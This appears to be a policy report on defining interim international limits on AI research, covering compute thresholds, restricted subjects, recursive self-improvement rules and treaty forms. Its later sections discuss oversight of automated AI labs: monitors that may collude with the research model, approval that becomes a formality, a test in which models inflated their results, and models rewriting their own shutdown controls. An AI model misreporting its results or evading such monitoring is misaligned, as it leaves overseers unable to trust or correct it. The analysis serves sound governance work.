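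MIRI's November draft has a narrower list, restricting only research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification. A new training method is now restricted only if it would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" or "dramatically reduce" the compute that such systems need. Work on a specific application, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, is allowed as long as it does not advance general capabilities.

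The November wording allows more harmless work but is harder to apply. A researcher whose method would cut training compute by 10% knows that the book's wording covers it, but under the November wording she has to guess whether the cut is dramatic. It probably isn't, so the rule might allow it, even though twenty such methods in a row would reduce compute to 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%, of the original.

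Both lists also depend on results that are unknown before the research is done. A researcher runs an experiment to find out whether an idea improves a model, so a rule on work that "would" improve it has to go by the researcher's aim. A subject list can be applied in advance only if its categories describe topics and aims, such as "new optimisers for general-purpose models", and not the size of the benefit.

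Some research is on the lists because it would make cheating easier. If developers could train a large model on many small clusters in different cities, inspectors would no longer know where to look. A more efficient chip uses less electricity for the same work, so a hidden data centre would be harder to find. An interim limit could sensibly restrict this research first, because doing so keeps a later treaty enforceable even if the parties have not yet agreed on anything else. Restricting chip research would also hold back many harmless uses of better chips, however. Scher mentions chip design only as a potential category.

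The lists also have a gap for techniques that improve a finished model without retraining it. The November draft's definition of frontier methods excludes anything that leaves a model's parameters unchanged, such as better prompting. Yet its commentary warns that a new prompting method could make an old model perform much better. The commentary on the research ban also says the ban should cover the algorithms that run a finished model, but the article mentions only methods for training general-purpose systems.

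Neither draft sorts its subjects into controlled and banned research. An international Research Controls division, with a representative from each party, would sort them and answer questions from researchers, and it could redraw the boundary. The article is therefore closer to a mandate for the division than to a finished definition. The division's decisions would matter a great deal, because states may not assist banned research, even by teaching or publishing it.

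The head of the technical body could immediately change the boundaries of restricted research, or a compute threshold, if delay would create a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. In the November draft, the council initially consists of the United States and China, and either can veto the change. The book's draft has a council of fifteen states, which would decide by majority if it could not reach consensus within 24 hours. Majority voting would make a new restriction easier to keep, but also easier to impose on a country that leads the field and objects.

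### Resulting capability

Both drafts also ban superintelligence itself, which they define as AI so far beyond humans that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The definition identifies the feared outcome clearly, but nobody can apply it to a project before the work starts, and testing a finished system against it would be dangerous.

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, an essay from September 2025, argues that nobody can enforce a law that identifies banned systems by the harm they cause until the harm has happened, and that human extinction "leaves no survivors to enforce it". It recommends banning measurable precursors instead, as it says nuclear treaties do with 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. For AI, it suggests capabilities such as replicating autonomously, acquiring resources on a large scale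 or deceiving people systematically, though only as illustrations. It also warns that if specialists don't define the precursors, policymakers will fall back on compute caps, which companies' lawyers will find ways around.

The nuclear comparison is looser than the essay suggests. Inspectors use 8 kg as a measure of how much missing plutonium would matter, and a state can legally own far more than that under safeguards. The figure works because inspectors can weigh plutonium, but there is no comparable unit for deception.

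The two treaty drafts avoid the lawyer's objection by providing that AI development that breaks the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Exceeding the compute cap would be enough, so nobody would have to prove what the developer intended or what the model could do. This makes the ban enforceable, but in practice it turns the ban back into a compute rule, with the same mistakes. A hospital group that trained a cancer model with 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and no permit would be assumed to be trying to build superintelligence, and neither draft lets it rebut the assumption.

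Miotti's treaty also sets a lower capability threshold, banning the development and use of "human-level" AI, meaning AI that performs as well as humans at a wide variety of intellectual tasks. That may have sounded distant in 2023, but by December 2026 a good lawyer could argue that the leading public models already qualify. The treaty would then ban ordinary use of them along with the research. If a definition like this does not specify which tasks count and how to measure performance on them, AI can come to meet it without anyone noticing when.

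Capability tests are more useful once a model exists. *The LLM Mirage* proposes detailed tests based on specific national security concerns, such as testing whether a model can write working attacks on deliberately vulnerable software in a closed environment. It distinguishes these from tests of knowledge. A model may answer detailed questions about the ingredients of a chemical weapon without being able to design a workable way of making one.

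Capability tests can be used to decide whether a research project may continue, but not whether it may begin. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body can pause a training run if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities. It also evaluates finished models to decide whether the compute thresholds and the list of restricted subjects need to change.

### Forbidden behaviour or use

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks governments to agree on things that AI systems must never do, or that people must never do with them. More than 300 prominent figures support the call, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, but it does not commit them to any particular line. The campaign offers examples and leaves the exact definitions to scientists and diplomats. The World Economic Forum (2025) likewise describes red lines as a starting point and not a complete list of unacceptable behaviour.

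Most of the examples would not restrict research. One would forbid states from giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons. A government can judge in advance whether a planned system would break this rule, and the rule interferes with almost no harmless work. But a company could comply and still build superintelligence. The same is true of the proposed bans on mass surveillance, on impersonating humans and on weapons that kill without meaningful human control.

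Two of the prohibitions the campaign suggests come closer to research. One would ban the development of AI that people cannot immediately shut down if they lose control of it. The other would ban the development and deployment of systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". This second prohibition overlaps with recursive self-improvement, which needs its own definition. Because of the word "capable", the prohibition would cover systems that could improve themselves without permission, even if they never do. An agent that writes good training code might qualify whenever somebody gives it access to its own weights. If the rule instead forbade systems to improve themselves without permission, inspectors could look for evidence of violations in a company's logs.

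It is also unclear who would update the red lines. The campaign wants an independent body to oversee a future treaty, but proposes no procedure for revising the prohibitions. There is more agreement about the risks than about the text of a prohibition. The campaign reports that the same six areas of risk, including loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, came up independently at each of its workshops. Yet participants at an event in Geneva still called for a shared understanding of what a red line is, according to the Global Network Initiative.

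### Six projects under the four definitions

The table below shows the differences using particular projects. The compute column uses MIRI's thresholds, and the subject column uses its November list. The capability column uses only the drafts' definition of superintelligence, without the assumption about unauthorised training, and the last column uses the Red Lines campaign's examples. The classifications are this report's own, and no official body has ruled on any of these cases.

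The projects are invented. The interpretability tool helps researchers see how an existing model reaches its answers, and takes 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP to train. The training algorithm halves the compute needed for a general-purpose model, though its inventors have tried it only on runs below 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. In the synthetic-data pipeline, an existing model writes practice problems for training the next one. The scattered training run uses 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP across 50 sites with eight H100s each. The new chip does twice as much AI work per watt. The medical model learns to read scans in a run of 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP.

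| Project | Training compute | Subject matter | Resulting capability | Behaviour or use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability tool | Free | Free, disputed | Free | Free |
| More efficient training algorithm | Free | Restricted, disputed | Free | Free |
| Synthetic-data pipeline | Free | Restricted, disputed | Free | Free, disputed |
| Training over many small sites | Needs approval | Restricted | Free | Free |
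| AI chip design | Free | Restricted, disputed | Free | Free |
| Narrow medical model | Needs approval | Free, disputed | Free | Free |

The capability column is the same in every row because none of these projects is a superintelligence. The compute and subject columns differ for four of the six projects. Compute thresholds would require approval for the medical model but leave the training algorithm unrestricted, although the algorithm contributes far more to general AI.

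The main dispute about the training algorithm is whether halving the compute counts as a dramatic reduction. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a halving equals about seven and a half months of ordinary progress, which seems enough to restrict the algorithm. But a developer could reply that other methods have reduced compute much more. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it about sevenfold on its own. The book's wording would settle the dispute because it covers any gain in efficiency.

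The data pipeline is harder to classify. Using a model to write text is not a training run, so no compute threshold applies until somebody trains on the results. The November draft's definition of frontier methods includes data generation, but its list of restricted research does not use that definition and refers only to training methods. A developer could argue that making better data is not a training method. If the model also ran the pipeline for its own successor without human approval, the red line on self-improvement might apply.

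A seemingly harmless interpretability tool that shows which parts of a model contribute most to its performance can also help someone build a smaller and cheaper model. The draft's definition of AI chips may include hardware designed for another purpose that works well for AI, so it could cover a better graphics chip for games.

The medical model is clearly exempt if it learns only from scans. Its exemption becomes doubtful if the company starts from a general chatbot and teaches it to reason better about diagnoses, because better reasoning might carry over to other subjects. One possible test is to apply the same method in an unrelated field, such as law or programming, and see whether it works equally well there. The scattered training run is the only project that both the compute threshold and the subject list cover without much argument. The draft counts chips that work together over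 a network as one cluster, so dividing the 400 chips among 50 sites would not exempt them.

### Purposes and lists in the Chemical Weapons Convention

Chemistry poses a similar difficulty, because factories use many of the same substances for medicines, plastics and poison gas. For this reason, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model for AI. The convention, in force since 1997, combines a general rule about purpose with lists of named chemicals.

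Under the general rule, as published on the website of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), all toxic chemicals and their precursors are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons, so chlorine is legal for treating water but not for use in a bomb. The "types and quantities" of the chemical must also be consistent with the purpose. A laboratory could not justify a large stockpile of sarin by saying it was developing antidotes.

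Intentions are hard to inspect, so the convention adds three lists, called Schedules. Schedule 1 mainly covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use that armies have used as weapons or that closely resemble such weapons. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but are not produced by industry in large quantities. Schedule 3 covers dangerous chemicals that industry may produce in large quantities.

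Inspectors use the Schedules to decide where to look and how closely. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", so an unlisted substance is still a weapon if somebody makes it to poison people. Inspectors can also visit some factories that make unlisted organic chemicals, according to *Fundamental Provisions* from NACWC, India's national authority for the convention.

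The nerve agent Novichok shows why the convention needs both parts. When attackers used it in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, it was not on any Schedule, but the general rule made the attack illegal anyway. On 16 October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of such chemicals, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). One member state objected, and the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* describes months of wrangling. The members adopted the change on 27 November 2019. It took effect on 7 June 2020, almost 20 months after it was proposed, according to the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019). It was the first time the members had updated the list, the Associated Press reported in *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to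 banned list* (2019).

Each new entry describes a chemical skeleton to which a chemist can attach various hydrocarbon groups. Every possible combination counts as listed, so a weapons maker cannot escape the list by slightly changing one of those groups.

Drafters could list some AI methods by family in the same way. "Training one model across sites joined by slow connections" describes a recognisable group of techniques that someone can check for by reading the code. Most methods would be harder to list. A laboratory can identify a molecule by its structure, which largely determines what the substance does, but programmers can write the same training idea in many ways or mix it with others, and its effect may depend on the size of the model and the data. A list also cannot name methods that nobody has invented yet, which are the main concern of a limit on research. And if officials described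 a newly discovered method precisely enough to ban it, they might also show others how to use it.

MIRI's whitelist avoids these last two difficulties by naming the permitted techniques. A new technique stays off the list until the technical body approves it, so nobody has to foresee it or describe it in public. Harmless innovations also have to wait for approval. The whitelist applies only to runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which limits these delays but means that the list of restricted subjects has to cover smaller experiments.

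The convention's rule about purpose transfers less well to AI. People who make chemical weapons usually mean to hurt someone, whereas AI companies mostly mean to sell useful products. The drafters' main fear is that superintelligence would destroy humanity without any human intending it. A treaty that exempted research with a peaceful purpose would exempt almost every AI laboratory in the world. The general rule therefore has to be based on the research's likely effect, as in the MIRI draft, where the test is whether a project would advance general capabilities.

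The test of types and quantities would be easier to adopt. Suppose a company says it is building a model to read medical scans, then asks for 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and a copy of most of the text on the internet. An inspector can see that the compute and data do not fit the stated purpose without understanding the algorithm. Drafters could ask every exempt project to declare its purpose, data and compute together, and treat a mismatch as a reason to investigate. This would help with the medical model in the table but not with the training algorithm, because its inventors do not need much compute or unusual data.

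Twenty months would be too long to update a list in an AI agreement, because at the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about sixfold in that time. Their emergency procedure is much faster, but it lets one official make a laboratory's current project illegal overnight, and a single veto can cancel the change. A general rule on research that advances general capabilities would at least apply while governments argued over the list, as the convention's purpose-based rule did in the Salisbury case.

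## Drawing the line at AI that improves AI

A limit can also depend on how much of the research AI does, regardless of the subject or the amount of compute used. Most proposals from late 2026 work this way and target recursive self-improvement.

According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon had all already published safety policies that covered risks such as autonomous AI improvement. Google DeepMind described the danger mainly as misuse, in which someone uses a model to speed up AI progress and then obtains or spreads other powerful models unsafely.

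AI laboratories began to automate more of their own research in 2026. In February, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), from the American think tank FAI, predicted that the leading laboratories would start automating large parts of their research that year. By September, an OpenAI employee was describing the training of new experimental models as largely automated, with people directing the experiments (Scribner, *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, 2026). Conitzer mentions a start-up called Recursive that was founded to build self-improving superintelligence. He also describes the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and left Anthropic with a widely shared post accusing both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

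A limit on self-improvement would suit a stopgap because it would leave existing products alone and slow the process most likely to advance faster than a treaty can be negotiated. Companies may also lose little by accepting it now, since AI cannot yet build its successor without people, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) quotes him as saying AI could become "capable of it in the near future". It may also turn out to be impossible. *Underdetermination at the frontier* quotes Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, as saying it "remains to be seen" whether the self-improvement loop can work without a human.

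This line is hard to draw because AI already does much of the work. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models write more than 80% of the code the company merges into its codebase. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group that had to list conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement, and its members soon found that they had to agree on what the term meant. Conitzer thinks recursive self-improvement is already happening if the term covers any process that AI greatly accelerates while people still do some steps. A ban based on that definition would close every leading laboratory, but one limited to research done without people would stop almost nothing yet.

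Some obvious wordings would also cover people the rule is not meant for. Conitzer, as an ordinary user, gave an AI model a single prompt asking it to train the largest language model it could, and it did so without further help. The resulting model was poor, but he would still have broken a rule against "AI that trains AI".

The word "self" causes problems too. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is. One model usually helps to build a different one, which may belong to another company. A treaty that banned a system from improving itself would still let two companies use their AI to improve each other's models. Drafters would do better to leave the word out and refer to the use of AI to improve frontier AI.

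### The four steps of the loop

Ginns and colleagues divide the loop into four steps: the AI proposes a change to itself or to the next model, implements it, tests it and adopts it. A drafter can write more precise rules for these steps than for the loop as a whole. At each step, people may do the work with some help from AI, approve what AI has done, or take no part.

| Step | A person does it with AI's help | AI does it and a person approves | AI does it alone |
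|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a change | A researcher asks a model for ideas | A model lists experiments and a researcher picks some | A model picks its own experiments |
| Implement it | An engineer writes code with suggestions | A model writes code and an engineer reviews it | A model merges its own code |
| Test it | A researcher designs the tests and reads the data | A model runs the tests and a researcher checks its report | A model decides whether the change worked |
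| Adopt it | Staff choose what goes into the next training run | A model recommends a change and a manager signs | A model starts the run |

Three degrees at each of four steps give 3<sup>4</sup> = 81 possible arrangements, and only one is self-improvement in the strict sense. People who disagree about whether a company is "doing RSI" may have different arrangements in mind.

Implementation has moved furthest to the right of the table, while proposing lags behind. The *Technical primer* from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, describes AI systems that propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The institute calls this growing delegation "AI R&D automation" and reserves "recursive self-improvement" for the case where no human intervention is needed.

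Testing can be fully automatic when the goal is a number. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve. Its Gemini models generate candidate algorithms, a program scores them, and the system keeps the better ones and varies them again. According to Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026) ("When AI begins to build itself"), Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to improve data centre scheduling, chip design and the training of AI. Three of the four steps ran without people, but people had chosen the score. In February 2026 OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had played an important part in its own creation, because the company had used early versions of the model to monitor and debug the training.

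### Thresholds by degree of automation

Somebody has to decide where closer supervision starts between ordinary coding help and a closed loop. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, launched a project to address this with an $875,000 grant because it saw "no agreed-upon signals" for when self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring. According to its description of the *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, there is broad agreement that self-improving systems need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on its form.

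In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the project's director, Jackson, separates routine AI development from true self-improvement and asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Judging configurations makes sense because the same model can be harmless as a coding assistant and dangerous once it can edit its own training code and start a training run. A capability test on the model alone would give the same result in both cases. But under this approach, a company can move a system across the line in an afternoon by changing its permissions, so an inspector needs the access records as well as the model.

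The Chinese commentary on Huxiu, a business news site, goes as far as attaching a rule to each degree. It objects that OpenAI's and Anthropic's own schemes start from a model's capabilities and the risk of catastrophe, and do not break the loop into parts. Its five levels are:

1. Ordinary research assistance, with no extra restrictions.
2. Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal, which has to run in isolation and leave logs.
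3. Systems that form their own hypotheses and change their own structure, with limits on their resources and compulsory outside testing.
4. Systems that do most of the research process, which need a special licence and continuous auditing.
5. Complete self-improvement, where unsupervised development is banned in principle and every experiment needs the highest security and a joint international assessment.

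AlphaEvolve would probably sit at level two. An interim limit would treat levels two to four as controlled research and ban only unsupervised work at level five. The boundary between levels three and four is the hard one to draw, because it depends on measuring "most of the research process", and the available measures are poor.

The author would also put four "gates" between the steps, restricting what a system may change, what resources it can obtain, who evaluates its work and who approves major changes. The evaluation gate is the most useful for a treaty. It prevents one system from both making a change and judging it, and inspectors could check that without deciding how autonomous the system is. A commentator wrote this scheme, so it is not evidence of the Chinese government's position. Still, its close resemblance to Western proposals suggests that the two sides could discuss the same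 scale.

### Amodei's speed limits

In his November outline for American legislation, Amodei describes self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, he writes in a passage Lifland quotes, Anthropic has for years used models for "mundane and unremarkable" work, such as speeding up the mathematical operations on its chips or writing code to filter data. At the other end, models build their successors "without any human intervention and understanding". He wants the law to prevent this without restricting the mundane work.

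He proposes a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Parekh notes that Anthropic's own 14-day wait exempts safety and security work.

The rule limits how often AI models can help build their successors, regardless of how much people are involved. If each model has to wait 60 days before it helps build the next, a chain can grow by at most six models a year, even if training takes no time. At 90 days the maximum is four, and at 14 days it is 26. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor.

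A waiting period delays progress less than this suggests, because research continues with the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 60-day wait postpones superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. (Lifland's estimates come from the same group's modelling, so the two do not confirm each other.) Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for argument's sake that six more generations of models separate the start of self-improvement from the danger. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, and he considers the offer grossly inadequate. Amodei argues, in The Straits Times' report, that even a short wait stops a new model from starting on its successor at once, and that Anthropic may lengthen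 the wait.

A treaty would have to define several of Amodei's terms. If "significantly greater" meant 10% better on an agreed index, a company could bring out ten versions, each 5% better than the last, and never wait. The tenth would be 1.63 times as good as the starting model (1.05<sup>10</sup>). In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, annawang (2026) avoids this by comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait. The second 5% step would then trigger the rule, since 1.05<sup>2</sup> is just over 1.10.

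Under the post's proposal, the waiting period would start when a company sent an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's weights. The company could use that version only for safety testing until the period ended. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so the company could not swap in a better model partway through, and even a small repair would restart the wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for instance to counter a model that was already causing damage. annawang would let the company keep training during the wait, fearing that a ban on training would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing and that better methods would accumulate in the meantime.

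Exempting smaller models from such a rule is risky. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) warn that a California bill would impose a waiting period of several months only on models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A new model below that threshold, they argue, can probably already outperform the older, larger models that companies could use after the wait.

The second speed limit in Amodei's outline would stop companies from training or deploying models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares a related scheme to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Stopping a dangerous deployment also doesn't stop the research behind the model, which spies could steal even if the company never built the model.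 The AI Futures Project would rather cap the share of compute that companies spend on AI research.

### Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act

Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat from California, wants a temporary outright ban on self-improving models. On 28 September 2026 he gave CNBC a summary of a planned bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026), who had not seen the bill itself, reported the next day in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that Khanna had not yet introduced it. It is unclear whether he has done so since, and this report can assess only the summary.

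The ban would cover models that recursively self-improve and models that autonomously change their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. It would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. The research would then be controlled instead of banned, and an interim international limit might end the same way. Employees who disable safeguards or logging, or who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system, would face criminal penalties. The bill would also ask the administration to seek enforceable agreements to deter China and other adversaries from building dangerous AI, so Khanna does not intend the United States to hold back alone indefinitely.

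Its second prohibition is easier to apply than its first. A log can show that a model rewrote its shutdown control, and hardly any legitimate research needs a model to do that unasked outside a test environment. There is no comparably clear sign that a model has broken the first prohibition, on AI that can "recursively self-improve". If the final text covers only self-improvement with no human involved, a company could comply by employing one person to press a button. If it also covers improvement done with substantial AI help, it would immediately ban current practice at OpenAI and Anthropic. Khanna says he drew on talks with safety organisations, including METR and MIRI, which might lead him to the broader reading.

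### Measuring AI's share of the research

A threshold such as "most of the research process" needs a number, and companies have begun to publish some candidates. The best known is Anthropic's figure for the share of its merged code that AI wrote, which rose from low single digits in early 2025 to more than 80%. This figure doesn't measure who decided what to write, and it can include code for billing pages and other products unrelated to research. A company that wanted a lower number could add code generated by an ordinary script. If AI wrote 80,000 of 100,000 lines, adding 60,000 lines of automatically generated configuration files would lower its share from 80% to 50%. The figure can also rise by at most about 20 percentage points more, even if human control goes from close supervision to none.

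Anthropic also reports that AI leads 26% of its AI research and development work, according to Ginns and colleagues. This figure is closer to what a treaty drafter needs, because leading a project includes proposing and judging changes. But who leads a project is a matter of judgement. A company could have a researcher write a one-line brief for every project and call the researcher its leader. A treaty would also have to specify the unit for measuring AI's share. If AI agents lead 90 small projects and people lead 10 that together use 90% of the compute, AI's share is 90% by number of projects but 10% by compute.

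OpenAI reports that agent workdays per researcher rose elevenfold in five months of 2026. This metric measures how much agents work, but it is weak evidence of how independent or useful they are. It rises if agents run all night without making progress, or if researchers resign and fewer people share the same agents. A company can lower it by giving more of its engineers the title of researcher, and a faster model could lower it by finishing a day's work in an hour. The growth rate is also a problem for negotiators. Elevenfold growth in five months means doubling about every six weeks, so a threshold set at twice the current level would probably be out of date before negotiations ended.

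The rate of capability gain can be measured without determining whether people or AI did the work. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled comes from outside the company, though Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and describes METR as having close ties to the industry. Companies can influence the measured rate by tuning models to the benchmarks or by holding back their best scores. Establishing a trend also takes months of data, and more compute or a clever human idea can raise the rate as easily as automation can. Reasonable analyses of Anthropic's data put the speedup both above and below a factor of 2, so whether a legal trigger at that level had been crossed would have depended on the analysis used.

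These numbers are too weak a basis for deciding what is legal. They would work better as grounds for an inspection, especially if the parties used several at once, because a trick that lowers one often doesn't affect the others. For example, hiding code behind configuration files does not slow a model's improvement. Companies would have to use common definitions and let an auditor see the underlying records, or each would report whichever version suited it.

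### A laboratory that works overnight

In a hypothetical laboratory, agents run 240 experiments a night on ways to train the company's next model. They propose, implement and test changes on their own, and by morning they have summarised 24 that seem to help. A researcher spends two hours reading the summaries and approves some of the changes for the shared training code. This is probably level four on the Chinese scale, so the laboratory would need a licence.

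One possible threshold would prohibit AI from changing the training of a frontier model without human approval. A laboratory that requires a researcher to approve changes to its shared code would seem to comply, but an agent there could still make six successive changes to its own experimental copy overnight, without anyone reviewing them. The rule could allow this because the copy is small, or require approval for every change, which would end overnight work. A compromise would let agents make a fixed number of successive changes, or use a fixed amount of compute, between approvals.

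The other candidate is Amodei's 60-day waiting period. This test depends only on how recently the company trained the model that runs the agents, not on the researcher's morning routine. The table assumes that the model was significantly more capable than its predecessors when it finished training, and that approval means approval before a change enters the shared code.

| Agents run on | A person approves each morning | Nobody approves |
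|---|---|---|
| A model that finished training 10 days ago | Approval rule allows it, waiting period forbids it | Both forbid it |
| A model that finished training 90 days ago | Both allow it | Approval rule forbids it, waiting period allows it |

The rules give different results in half the cases. A waiting period alone would permit a fully automated laboratory, which Amodei wants to prevent, as long as its agents were at least three months old. If the treaty required only approval, a company's newest model could start work on its successor immediately. A treaty could combine the rules, so that a company using agents overnight would need both an older model and a reviewer.

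### When approval becomes a formality

The researcher in the example has five minutes for each of the 24 summaries. If the agents' output grew as fast as OpenAI's agent workdays, five months later she would have 264 summaries and 27 seconds for each. She would presumably start approving whatever looked normal.

Conitzer worries about this even when there is plenty of time. He compares it to a judge deciding on bail who sees that an opaque computer system has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple system in a familiar setting, he doubts that people would challenge a superhuman AI's endorsement of an even more capable one. The summaries may also be wrong. A reviewer who read only the final reports in Epoch AI's test could easily have missed that the models had inflated their results. Westover expects a similar problem when companies have to argue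 that a model is safe. Nobody knows how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, and the pressure to continue is large, so companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

One reply is to reserve human decisions for the actions that matter most. Ginns and colleagues would have researters sort actions into risk tiers before a project starts. Routine work would go ahead at full speed, but every successor model, and any change to the next model's training or to the tests used to evaluate it, would need a written case and a human signature. All the agents' actions would pass through a gateway, which is ordinary software that records them and can halt them. A monitoring model from the same company would check each action, and a second one from a different company would have to approve any unusual action. If a monitor froze the work, only a member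 of an external review panel could restart it, so a manager could not restart it to meet a deadline.

By its inventors' own assessment, the design would have stopped three of five imagined incidents before they took effect. They admit that a monitor from the same company may share the research model's blind spots or collude with it. The second monitor would need access to a competitor's most valuable secrets, which no company is likely to allow unless the law requires it. The inventors offer the design as a substitute for a moratorium because they do not expect agreement on one, but a treaty could just as well make it the condition for controlled research.

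Supporters of waiting periods argue instead that a required wait cannot become a formality in the same way, because an auditor can check it using a model's fingerprint and a log of its use, without judging whether the research is safe.

Inspectors could also test the reviewers. They might insert changes with known faults into the morning's summaries and count how many the researcher rejects. A laboratory whose staff approved most of them would lose the right to rely on approval. A stricter version, based on the word "understanding" in Amodei's description of full self-improvement, would require the reviewer to explain, without the model's help, why a change works. That would be a real obstacle to a closed loop, but it would also restrict much human research, since engineers have long adopted training methods because they improved the results, and worked out the reasons later or not at all.

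## Choosing the legal form and the first parties

A definition of restricted research binds nobody until states adopt it in some legal form. They could sign a short agreement, apply a longer treaty before ratifying it, announce matching national moratoria, have the UN Security Council impose the rule, or start with a political declaration and make it law later. The forms differ mainly in how fast they take effect and how easily a state can withdraw.

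| Form | Time to take effect | Legal force | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short interim agreement | Weeks to years | Binding, if the parties intend it to be | The main rivals have to agree on a text |
| Provisional application of a treaty | From signature | Binding while it lasts | A state can usually end it by giving notice |
| Parallel national moratoria | Days | None between states | Each government can resume when it likes |
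| Security Council resolution | Days to months | Binding on every UN member | Any of five states can veto it |
| Political declaration | Days to months | None | States may never follow it up |

Two governments can create legal duties in a document with any title, as long as both intend to. An agreement on AI research could fit on a page or two, with one duty, its exceptions, a way of checking compliance and an end date. The slow parts are the bargaining and, in many countries, approval by a legislature.

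Provisional application avoids the wait for ratification. Article 25 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force, if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states otherwise agree to it. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention but accepts most of it as customary law. States could negotiate a full AI treaty and apply only its research articles from the day they sign. Syria used provisional application in September 2013, when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and agreed to apply it immediately instead of after the usual 30 days. Inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October, two weeks before the convention formally bound Syria.

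A state that is applying a treaty provisionally can normally stop by telling the other states that it does not intend to join. Russia did this in 2009 with the Energy Charter Treaty, which it had signed in 1994 but never ratified. Until a state stops, though, the treaty's duties are binding. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos for actions Russia took while it was applying the treaty provisionally. An AI treaty could make leaving harder by requiring several months' notice.

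A Security Council resolution is the only form that could bind every country at once. Resolution 1540 requires all UN members to outlaw non-state actors making or acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and to control related materials. Most frontier AI developers are companies, which are also non-state actors, so a resolution on AI research could copy this structure and require every state to legislate. The Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously in April 2004, seven months after President Bush proposed it, but implementation was much slower. States had six months to report on their laws, and several still hadn't done so nearly two decades later. Some governments also object in principle to fifteen states making law for everyone else.

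The larger obstacle is that the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto a resolution. One therefore can't force an AI limit on the United States or China, but if both had already accepted a limit, a resolution could extend it to other countries.

A declaration may later become binding law if states give up little when they make it. In October 1963 the UN General Assembly called on states not to put nuclear weapons into orbit, after the United States and the Soviet Union had both said they had no plans to. The Outer Space Treaty made this a legal duty in 1967. Fully automated self-improvement may be in a similar position now, since, according to Amodei, no AI can yet build its successor without people. Companies would give up little by promising not to do it today, but much more once they were able to do it.

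### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The best-known parallel moratorium started without an agreement. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons if the other powers did too. The United States and Britain carried on with their planned tests. That summer, Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva and concluded that about 170 stations on land and ten on ships could monitor a ban. President Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when treaty talks would begin. The Soviet Union held its last test before the pause on 3 November, and for almost three years after that none of the three powers held a test explosion.

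They stopped only test explosions. Weapons design, production and preparations for new tests continued, and scientists at Los Alamos ran a few dozen experiments with nuclear yields equivalent to well under a kilogram of TNT. The stations were never built, so each side relied on its own seismographs and on aircraft that sampled the air for fallout. These methods worked well for large tests in the atmosphere but badly for small ones underground.

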